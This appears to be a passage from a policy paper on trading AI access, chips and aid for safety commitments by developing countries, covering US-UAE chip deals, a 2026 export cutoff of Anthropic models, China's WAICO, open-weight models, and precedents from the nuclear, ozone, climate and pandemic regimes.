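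### What the Emirates gave for chips

The exchange with the United Arab Emirates has the clearest terms. Under the May 2025 framework, the United States and the Emirates planned a one-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to match this with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The chips arrived slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* explains that older rules still required American approval after the diffusion rule ended. When the first chips were approved, some American officials thought the security conditions were too vague, according to Bloomberg's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). American cloud companies were to own and run most of the chips, and the Emirati company G42 was to get a fifth.

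In July 2026, fourteen months after the framework, the United States let the Emirati government and certain companies buy chips without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's defence partnership, its support for an American military operation, and its commitment to stop the diversion and misuse of technology. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) identifies the operation as part of the war against Iran and reports that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the same status.

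Two Emirati AI companies will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" or BIS extends it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The rule does not define this condition, which may require them to change their ownership or move their headquarters.

Neither BIS nor Morgan Lewis lists model evaluations or incident reports among the terms, though this was probably the best opportunity so far to ask for them. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a one-gigawatt site could run about 670,000 chips. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed for the imaginary data centre, the site would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about four days. A licence could have required the operator to report training runs of that size.

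Washington may not have wanted such a term, since it would have trouble demanding tests in Abu Dhabi that it does not require at home. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 executive order on frontier models sets up a voluntary scheme in which American developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

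Poorer countries cannot offer most of what the Emirates did. Senegal cannot match its investments in American data centres or offer much help in a war. Two lessons still apply. Emirati companies accepted demanding rules on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, so recipients will accept outside requirements on their data centres if the benefit is large enough. If a rich military partner waited fourteen months and still got undefined terms, a small government should expect no better unless it gets firm dates in writing.

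### The American export programme and the June cutoff

The United States also promotes AI sales through the American AI Exports Program, now called the "SI" Exports Program because government documents now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 16 November, the day BIS published the new chip rule, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that may offer packages under the program. Each package covers hardware, data, models, security and applications, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

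American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". Chips for Peace also has a menu of benefits, but here the foreign government is a customer and the sellers get the special treatment, through faster export reviews and priority when officials refer projects for federal financing. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and stop using it to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If they are right, the programme adds little to what a country could already buy, and so gives Washington little to bargain with.

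Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, comes closer to paying countries to take on a duty. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan, though its declaration is not binding. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department plans grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would verify the origin of chips and other goods and speed up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports and customs. Panama would get faster customs clearance, and the United States would learn more about where chips go. A provider that wanted incident reports could similarly pay for a reporting office.

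The programme's main weakness became obvious on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now under export controls for everywhere outside the United States and every foreigner inside it. The department acted after another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply, as Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported.

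Foreign customers lost access to the models for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said that officials willing to do this no longer cared about the strategy behind the export programme (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that even a short embargo strengthens the demand for "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on. By Kerry's count, 46 countries were already publicly funding some 135 sovereign AI projects.

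The cutoff matters for a safety bargain because the threat of losing access persuades a country to comply only if complying protects its access. A health ministry that had adopted every safety rule would have lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. But people who worry about frontier risk may think the Commerce Department was right to act on a failed safeguard, and a careful provider will sometimes have to withdraw a model. A benefit-sharing agreement could allow for this by guaranteeing an older model as a fallback, or by requiring advance notice except in emergencies.

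Days later, at the G7 summit in France, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. Washington could withhold this access, so it could make it conditional on evaluations or incident reports. It is unclear whether a poor country could qualify as a trusted partner, and the Emirati case suggests that defence ties and investment would count for more than a testing laboratory.

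### What companies ask for

OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, in coordination with the American government. It offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens and start national funds for AI companies. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI leads with its partners. Early host countries included the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Argentina, where local investors or energy companies were expected to pay much of the construction cost.

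OpenAI said it would keep improving its own safety controls, but the launch terms did not require partner governments to adopt frontier safety rules. The company wanted capital, electricity, sites and users. Countries with cheap energy or rich investors can offer these, but a country like Malawi has less to offer and would probably get software and training at most.

Companies could in principle ask for more. A developer that adapts its model to Kiswahili could ask the Kenyan government to report serious misuse, which would benefit both. But a company that asked for inspections of a national data centre might lose the contract to a competitor that did not. Companies also cannot guarantee continued access, because their governments can stop sales, as the US government did when Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5.

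### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, counts 16 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa.

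According to SESEC, the agreement creates a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can admit observers and set up working groups. Any state may join WAICO, which has three priorities. It will build members' AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will match countries that need AI with suppliers and encourage members to develop open-source AI together. It will also support the UN's work on AI governance.

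The safety provisions are general. SESEC describes a commitment to reduce risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", and China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions keeping AI's development beneficial, safe and equitable. Neither mentions evaluations, thresholds, incident reports or any specific duty for members beyond cooperation. A summary can omit a clause, but probably not a binding duty to test frontier models, which would have been the most newsworthy part of the agreement.

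President Xi Jinping said China would fund 5,000 AI research projects for developing countries over the next five years, along with training, seminars and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). He addressed the offer to groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, most of whose members have not joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A government therefore does not seem to need WAICO membership to benefit, so membership has little value as an incentive.

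Members give China diplomatic weight and help it present itself as the voice of developing countries. They account for almost half the world's land and population, by a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia through AI capacity-building. China's focus on capacity-building also matches governments' priorities. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked it first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

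Members may face a larger burden later if they end up adopting Chinese-led standards in practice, a possibility SESEC raises. A regulator with three staff would find it easiest to use whatever tests a WAICO working group produced. If those tests covered dangerous capabilities, WAICO could spread frontier evaluations without requiring anyone to agree to them. China's telecommunications research academy has already invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks for large models, though it has not made China's help depend on taking part.

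### Why open-weight models weaken access offers

China's most important rival offer may be its cheap open models, which other countries can use without signing an agreement. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, and Beijing presents them as a public good that could narrow inequality in AI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East rated it level with the leading American models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expected many Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months and noted that American export controls cannot restrict them.

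Suppose a hosted American model is worth 100 a year to a ministry and a free open model is worth 80. With the compliance cost of 20 and safety gain of 5 used earlier, and no rival offer to give up, the ministry accepts safety rules in exchange for the American model only if it thinks delivery is more than 75% likely. That is a lot to assume after June 2026, and a downloaded model carries no risk of non-delivery.

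Open-weight models still cost money to run. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten 140-gigabyte chips. Renting ten chips at $2.50 an hour each costs $219,000 a year, not counting staff and electricity, and a busy service would need many more chips. Most governments could afford that but a district hospital could not, so providers could still offer compute as part of a deal.

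Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models, as American companies have. A ministry that already had Kimi K3 could keep using it but would have no claim on its successors, and the model would lose value as better ones appeared. Access to new models would then become a stronger bargaining tool again.

Open models are a problem for safety as well as for bargaining. CEPA warned that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5. A country that turns down a hosted model with safety conditions may therefore end up using an open model with fewer guardrails and no outside monitoring. A provider that cares about safety should keep its conditions light enough to avoid this.

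### Countries that accept both offers

Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and Pax Silica, and its leaders signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for mandatory testing. Kenya and South Africa, also founding members of WAICO, signed it too. These governments evidently don't think they have to choose between Chinese capacity-building and frontier safety, at least while neither requires much of them.

Joining WAICO has not obviously led to American punishment either. The founding members Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are on the November licence list, but so are Singapore and Thailand, which have not joined. Kenya, Kazakhstan and many other members are not on the list. This pattern fits the stated concern about chip diversion better than it fits retaliation.

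Accepting both offers is harder for a single data centre. The imaginary site with 2,000 chips can rent up to 750 of them to Chinese customers and needs Washington's permission for more. If Chinese companies would have rented the whole site, accepting the American chips means losing most of that business. In the joining condition, that business is a rival offer the country has to give up, although it can stay friendly with both sides overall. A ministry can also run a Chinese model on American chips, because the rule limits who rents the compute, not which model they run.

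Developing countries can play the United States and China against each other, which works well for getting training, model access and diplomatic support but less well for advanced chips. This competition also works against safety conditions, because a provider that asks for inspections makes a worse offer than a rival that does not.

### The coercion and dependency objection

Critics can argue that even a generous offer in return for safety rules is coercive, because a few providers control something that developing countries need, switching away from a provider is expensive once a country has built on its technology, and the provider can withdraw that technology whenever it likes. A government in that position would accept almost any rule, so its agreement would not show that it thought the rule was fair. Wiaterek and Snoeij raise the related worry that "sharing" may mirror dependency while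 strengthening the countries that already lead in AI.

The first premise is clearly true of advanced chips, and the Emirati deal shows that even great wealth does little to change it. Unequal power does not by itself make a deal coercive, since small countries trade with large ones every day. The complaint is stronger in cases like the November rule, which threatens import restrictions and so leaves those who refuse worse off than before.

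Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its huge market to demand better terms, including for other developing countries. OpenAI has more to lose in India than in Togo, so Togo would probably need to bargain with its neighbours or through a country like India. India might, however, use its leverage mainly for itself.

The second premise is lock-in. Suppose a government values one company's cloud services at 100 a year and the best alternative at 80. It will accept terms that cost it up to 20 a year. Three years later, its tax and health systems run on that cloud, and moving them would cost 60. If the company then makes a new demand, the government will accept costs of up to 80 that year before leaving. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Full packages make it worse. Salesforce's export package, for example, puts a government's data management, AI agents and applications on Salesforce's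 own cloud.

The June cutoff is strong evidence for the third premise, that providers can withdraw access. But Washington asked nothing of foreign users in return for restoring it, so the cutoff is evidence of unreliability more than coercion. Guarantees and backup suppliers help with unreliability, whereas coercion calls for limits on what a provider may demand.

Defenders of these deals reply that recipients enter them voluntarily. This answers the objection to the original terms, which a government can easily refuse, but not to a safety rule that the provider adds three years later. A fair contract could state every condition at the start, let the recipient take its data when it leaves, and require the provider to pay for the move if the provider changes the terms. Providers may resist the last clause because it would remove the power that lock-in gives them.

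The existence of several providers is a better reply, and open models have made it much stronger. It is weakest for chips, but China has used only Chinese chips to build what MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls the world's fastest supercomputer, so it may one day export enough of them to give buyers a real choice. Competition lets recipients avoid reasonable conditions as well as oppressive ones, which is a problem for safety advocates. If the United States and China agreed on one modest safety condition, such as incident reporting, neither could attract recipients by waiving it, but recipients would again face a single bargaining position on that point.

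Under multilateral control, the members of an organisation would decide together when to withdraw a benefit. This makes a sudden cutoff for political reasons less likely, because one government could not order it alone. The protection is weaker when the supply still comes from one country. The June order applied to every foreigner, so a UN computing hub that rented Fable 5 for its members would have lost the model on the same day as other foreign users.

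A regional hub that owned its chips and ran open-weight models would have kept working, and its members could set its safety rules. It would need someone to pay for new chips every few years, and an exporting state could still refuse to license their export. The members would also have to filter dangerous requests and investigate misuse themselves.

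## Lessons from nuclear, ozone, climate and pandemic treaties

Governments traded benefits for restraint or cooperation long before AI, and some of those bargains are old enough to show who paid and who complied. Several AI proposals borrow from the nuclear bargain, but the promised benefits probably mattered less in that bargain than in any of the others.

### Nuclear technology

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article IV gave all members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful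 uses, with due consideration for developing areas.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify how much aid is owed, when, or by whom, so a developing country that received nothing could not easily prove a breach. Much of the aid comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps about 150 countries and territories with work such as cancer radiotherapy, crop breeding and water surveys. Member states pay into its main fund voluntarily and usually come close to the annual target, which was roughly €90 million in the early 2020s. Split equally, that is about €600,000 a year for each recipient, less than the price of a modern radiotherapy machine.

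The programme is also a weak incentive because a country qualifies by joining the IAEA, whether or not it has joined the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have received help. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which Washington then listed as sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million between them from 1997 to 2007. The IAEA's board can cut a country off. It suspended 22 projects in Iran in 2007, after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

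Aid on this scale can't explain why nearly every country joined. Security explains more, because a country without a bomb gains if its neighbours don't get one either, and many members also had a superpower's protection. In the joining condition, most of the incentive came from the safety gain s and little from the benefit B. This is evidence for the view that developing countries will sign frontier AI rules out of self-interest, though a nuclear-armed neighbour is a much more obvious threat than a misaligned model in California.

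Trade limits had more effect than aid, at least until 2008. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and from 1992 its members refused to sell reactors or fuel to almost any country outside the five weapon states unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused, and by the mid-2000s its reactors were running well below capacity because it was short of uranium.

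The Nuclear Suppliers Group had barred nuclear exports to India because India had not opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. In September 2008, the group's 45 members exempted India from this rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors under inspection, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and kept the other eight reactors closed to inspectors. India therefore got much of what other countries had got for giving up nuclear weapons, without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

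Defenders of India's exemption from nuclear trade rules reasonably argue that inspecting 14 reactors is better than inspecting a handful, and that thirty years of exclusion had not disarmed India. But the exemption also showed other governments that a large enough country can wait for better terms. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. An AI agreement that withheld chips from non-members would face the same problem with India, because it has a big market, a software industry and a strategic position that the United States values.

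The most direct exchange of aid for nuclear restraint was made outside the usual procedures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, an American-led group would build it two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. The plutonium freeze held for eight years. But the builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, and two months later American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The deal collapsed, and North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Each side had some grounds for saying the other had defaulted. The oil came in instalments and arrived more or less as promised, but the reactors were never finished, and North Korea could not use them until they were.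 A data centre offered in return for supporting AI safety rules would have the same drawback.

### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best case for benefit-sharing. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had used little of these chemicals and wanted refrigerators.

Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay each cut by ten years. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The delay benefited developing countries and cost rich countries no money, but it did some harm to the ozone layer.

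Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it was following the protocol's limits anyway. Because the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership, it is easier to defend as fair than the broad AI import ban in the Trager plan. It was also a strong penalty, because nearly all CFC producers had joined and non-members had almost nobody to buy from.

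In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply. China and India had not yet joined the treaty, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone other countries' cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

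The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost a factory faces because of the treaty. If a refrigerator maker would have spent $1 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment that works without CFCs costs $1.4 million, the fund pays $400,000. This gives both sides a way to calculate what is owed, which neither Article IV of the NPT nor any AI pledge provides.

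Members then tied the developing countries' duties to the money. Under Article 5(5), developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and of technology transfer. The next two paragraphs turn this into a procedure:

1. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps, and still cannot comply because the money or technology has not come, notifies the treaty's secretariat in writing.
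2. The secretariat passes the notice to all members, who decide at their next meeting what to do.
3. Until that meeting, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country over the matter.

This is close to the strategy in the delivery condition, where the recipient stops complying if the provider stops paying. It is less severe than a grim trigger because the members meet and can repair the exchange. Rich countries also faced a potential loss every year, since CFC factories in China could have kept running.

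The executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither side can outvote the other. The committee also learned to pay in stages. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC factories, and it released each yearly instalment after verifying the cuts.

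Donors have paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991. Its budget was $540 million for 2021–23 and $965 million for 2024–26. Every UN member has joined the treaty, and developing countries almost completely met the 2010 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

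Some producers still violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the rise to eastern China. China cracked down and emissions fell again. The factories had been missing from official reports for years, but air sampling revealed their emissions without any government having to admit an inspector.

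The Montreal Protocol also benefited from circumstances that had little to do with its design. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and some of them, like DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The total cost was modest. It is hard to say how much the protocol's Multilateral Fund contributed to its success, though the timing of China's and India's accession suggests that the fund influenced the two countries whose participation mattered most.

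### Climate

Climate negotiators copied the ozone clause, Article 5(5), in almost the same words, but the result has been much worse. Under Article 4(7) of the 1992 UN climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver finance and technology.

The climate convention copied the clause but not the provisions that supported it. It has no short list of factories to convert, and no notification procedure that suspends a country's duties. It does have a rule on incremental costs, but nobody can precisely calculate the incremental cost of changing a whole energy system. Many developing countries say that the money is missing, but this does not change anyone's legal position.

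At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, rich countries committed to a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They made the offer in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", a condition aimed partly at China, which was resisting outside checks on its emissions. The OECD, which tracks the money for rich countries, counts the following amounts.

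| Year | Climate finance counted | Difference from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | −$16.7 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | −$10.4 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | +$15.9 billion |

Rich countries met the climate finance goal two years late, and what counts as meeting it is disputed. In 2022 loans made up about 69% of the public money, and the total included nearly $22 billion of private investment that public funds had helped to attract. The charity Oxfam counted only what the support was worth to recipients and put the 2020 figure at no more than $24.5 billion, less than a third of the official total. Governments had never agreed on how to count, so neither figure is simply wrong.

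Donors fell $27 billion short of their climate finance pledge over 2020 and 2021, which is several times what they have paid into the ozone fund since it was created. Yet few people call the ozone fund a broken promise. Donors seem to earn more trust by keeping a small pledge than by paying most of a much larger one.

The missed goal affected later talks, though the effect is hard to isolate. Developing-country negotiators brought it up repeatedly. When governments set its successor in Baku in November 2024, rich countries offered to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, while developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion. India's delegate objected after the chair had declared the text adopted, and called the sum "an optical illusion". The offer was larger than the missed goal, but developing countries trusted it less, as the joining condition predicts when p has fallen.

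Developing countries nevertheless stayed in the Paris Agreement and kept submitting plans. Many split their promises into a part they would carry out alone and a part that depended on foreign support. Kenya's 2020 plan, for instance, was to cut emissions 32% below their projected level by 2030, with foreign support covering roughly four-fifths of the cost. This may also be the most likely response to an unreliable AI provider, with governments signing the rules but carrying out only the small part they would fund themselves.

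### Pandemics

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians would probably not have been able to afford the vaccine. Vaccine makers needed the samples, and other countries needed them to track how the virus was changing. After four years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote, unanimously adopted a compromise in 2011, the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. The Framework is an Assembly resolution, not a treaty, but the contracts under it bind the companies that sign them.

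Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to a WHO network of laboratories. A vaccine company that wants a sample signs a standard contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, or reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay a yearly cash contribution, which goes to laboratories and surveillance in developing countries and to pandemic response.

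According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, companies have paid $350 million, WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, and 86 countries have received support. That is about $23 million a year, or an average of at most about $4 million per supported country over the whole period. WHO has also secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If factories made 8 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would get about 880 million.

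The cash has arrived and has been useful. The vaccines are still only promised, and there has been no flu pandemic since 2011 to test that promise. A contract with a company may not be enough to secure them, because a government can stop exports. India stopped exports of Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, during its own wave of infections, and Covax, the scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, lost its main supplier for months. Anthropic's foreign customers had the same experience in June 2026.

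The 2011 arrangement covers only physical samples of certain flu viruses, not their genetic sequences. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence, without needing a sample. A country that withholds virus samples therefore has much less leverage than Indonesia had in 2007, unless it also withholds their genetic sequences.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is supposed to fix this. Under Article 12, countries share samples and sequences quickly, and companies share benefits "on an equal footing" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production, with at least 10% of production donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a fixed share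 of production was one of developing countries' main requests. All parts of the system have to start at the same time, so that countries are not sending samples before companies have committed to sharing benefits.

Other parts of the agreement are weaker. Governments fund poorer members "subject to" their own available resources. The compliance committee will be non-punitive and can only make recommendations. Technology transfer, the last point negotiators settled, happens "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. The South Centre's demand for mandatory transfer of AI technology would need the consent of the same governments.

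### Where the pandemic annex stands

The Pandemic Agreement left the details of the exchange to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Negotiators were meant to finish the annex by May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and the Assembly gave them another year. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported a calm mood, some convergence and no consensus. On 13 November they repeated that they would finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

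The main disagreement is over when a company's duty begins. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, most of them in the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, proposed standard contracts that users would sign before getting any sample or sequence. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) sums up their rule as "no contract, no transfer". Companies would pay up to 1.5% of the gross revenue from each product, so a company whose vaccine earned $10 billion in a year would owe up to $150 million. WHO could cut off companies that broke their contracts.

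The European Union and other industrialised countries argue that contracts which apply in full from the earliest research, whatever its purpose, would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to get their pathogens elsewhere (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The EU proposes a "hybrid" system that would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different routes of access. The Africa Group proposes a "federated" system in which the country where a pathogen was found keeps control of the samples and raw data.

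The South Centre replies that a route without registration leaves no way to know who used a sequence, for what, or whether they owe anything. It also criticizes a March 2026 draft that bound countries to share pathogens but did not require governments to make companies share benefits. The draft had also dropped a requirement that a minimum number of manufacturers join before countries' duties began. That threshold would protect countries at the start of a bargain, much as Article 5(5) of the ozone treaty protects them later on.

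The EU's chief negotiator has criticised the developing countries' position as a "transactional approach". *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity in September, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. Pakistan, speaking for another region, rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" as a replacement. In the AI debate, critics who worry about coercion object to conditions on benefits because providers would set them. Developing countries want the strictest conditions on offer in the pandemic treaty talks because they hold something everyone needs and can set the conditions themselves.

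Rich countries can also bypass the bloc by making deals with individual members. A 2025 South Centre brief criticised proposed US agreements that would give African countries health aid in exchange for sharing specimens. If enough countries accept such terms, the bloc's samples are worth less. Research ICT Africa has warned African governments of the same danger in AI deals.

*Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* argues that access-for-benefits trades are fundamentally flawed and cannot achieve equity. One reason to take this seriously is that such trades reward countries for what they happen to hold, and the country with a valuable virus sample is not necessarily the one with the most need. A poor country with no outbreak can bargain only as a member of the group. The problem would be worse in AI bargains, because the countries with data centres to inspect are mostly better off than those without.

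### Five features compared

The cases differ on five features that the bargaining models suggest should matter.

| Bargain | Can members withhold the benefit from outsiders? | Does payment keep pace with duties? | Recipients' share of control | Can others verify compliance? | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NPT) | Partly: reactors and fuel, but not IAEA aid | No | Seats on the IAEA board, none in most export decisions | Well for declared material, less well for secret sites | Limits on nuclear trade, waived for India |
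| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Half of the fund's committee | Yes, partly through air samples | Trade ban |
| Climate ($100 billion) | In principle, but nearly every country is a member | No | Half the board of one fund, little say over the rest | Emissions mostly, finance poorly | None |
| Flu samples | Partly: cash yes, surveillance no | Cash yearly, vaccines only in a pandemic | Equal vote in the Assembly | Yes, through contracts and sample tracking | Companies get no samples |
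| Pandemic annex | Undecided | All parts start together | Equal vote, control of samples disputed | Disputed | Undecided |

The ozone regime has all five features and the best result, while climate finance has the fewest features and the worst record of delivery. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from one another or from everything else that made ozone easy, so they don't show that the features cause success. Ozone was also the cheapest problem to solve, and governments may be more willing to agree to generous procedures when a problem is cheap to solve.

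The nuclear case does not fit a simple checklist of what makes a bargain last. Benefits did not keep pace with duties, recipients had little control over nuclear trade, and a large country outside the treaty eventually gained access to that trade. Still, only four countries beyond the original five have nuclear weapons today. A bargain can survive many design flaws when its members want the rule for its own sake.

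The other features seem to depend on verification. The ozone committee could pay China in stages only because somebody could count CFCs, and the flu contracts work because WHO knows which company received which sample. Without such records, a provider cannot tell whether to pay, and a recipient cannot show that it has earned the money. Payments need to be counted too, as climate finance shows. Governments measure emissions fairly well but still argue about whether the $100 billion arrived.

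### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

The nuclear powers that signed the NPT owned their weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that promises model access is promising something it doesn't own. There are few of these companies, though, and Belfield thinks frontier rules could focus on five to ten firms. The closest precedent is the flu framework, under which WHO signs contracts directly with manufacturers. Those manufacturers sign because they want something from WHO's laboratories, and it is less clear what OpenAI or Moonshot would want from a UN body.

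A bigger difference is that AI changes quickly, while CFCs are the same molecules today as in 1987. WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and if they finish the annex in May 2027, the process will have taken about five and a half years. If the cost of training a dangerous model fell tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, it would drop about 500-fold in that time, and a compute threshold chosen at the start of negotiations would be useless by the end.

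The ozone treaty partly solves this problem by letting members tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list without another round of ratifications. The change binds all members six months after they receive formal notice. At the rate above, training costs would still fall by over 40% in those six months, which is tolerable. But some researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review want thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. Governments could hardly meet that often, and under one of the treaty proposals in the review they would meet at least once a year. A technical committee would therefore have to make most of the changes, and countries with smaller staffs would be less able to check its work.

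Excluding a country from a technology works better when the country cannot get it or a substitute elsewhere. After 1993, a country outside the ozone treaty could hardly buy CFCs anywhere, and alternatives to CFCs soon existed. Exclusion could work better for AI chips than it did for nuclear goods. By Belfield's figures, each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Exclusion hardly works for AI models while strong Chinese ones are free to download. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the NPT together, and both enforced it on their allies. The United States and China have no comparable joint position on AI, so a country excluded by one can turn to the other, except for the best chips.

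AI safety is also much harder to measure than CFC reductions. The ozone fund could pay per tonne of a chemical that a factory stopped using, but no evaluation can prove a model safe. Inspectors can, however, count chips as they count fuel rods, and donors can check whether a country has a staffed incident team that files its reports on time. A deal based on these checks would depend on hardware and effort rather than safety itself, which would probably make it more durable.

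Donors paid China and India to comply with the ozone treaty because both had CFC factories to close. Most developing countries have no frontier AI training to stop, so the incremental cost of their compliance is small and a fund could cover all of it. But rich countries would also lose little in the short run by not paying, which is the situation that led to the shortfalls in climate finance.

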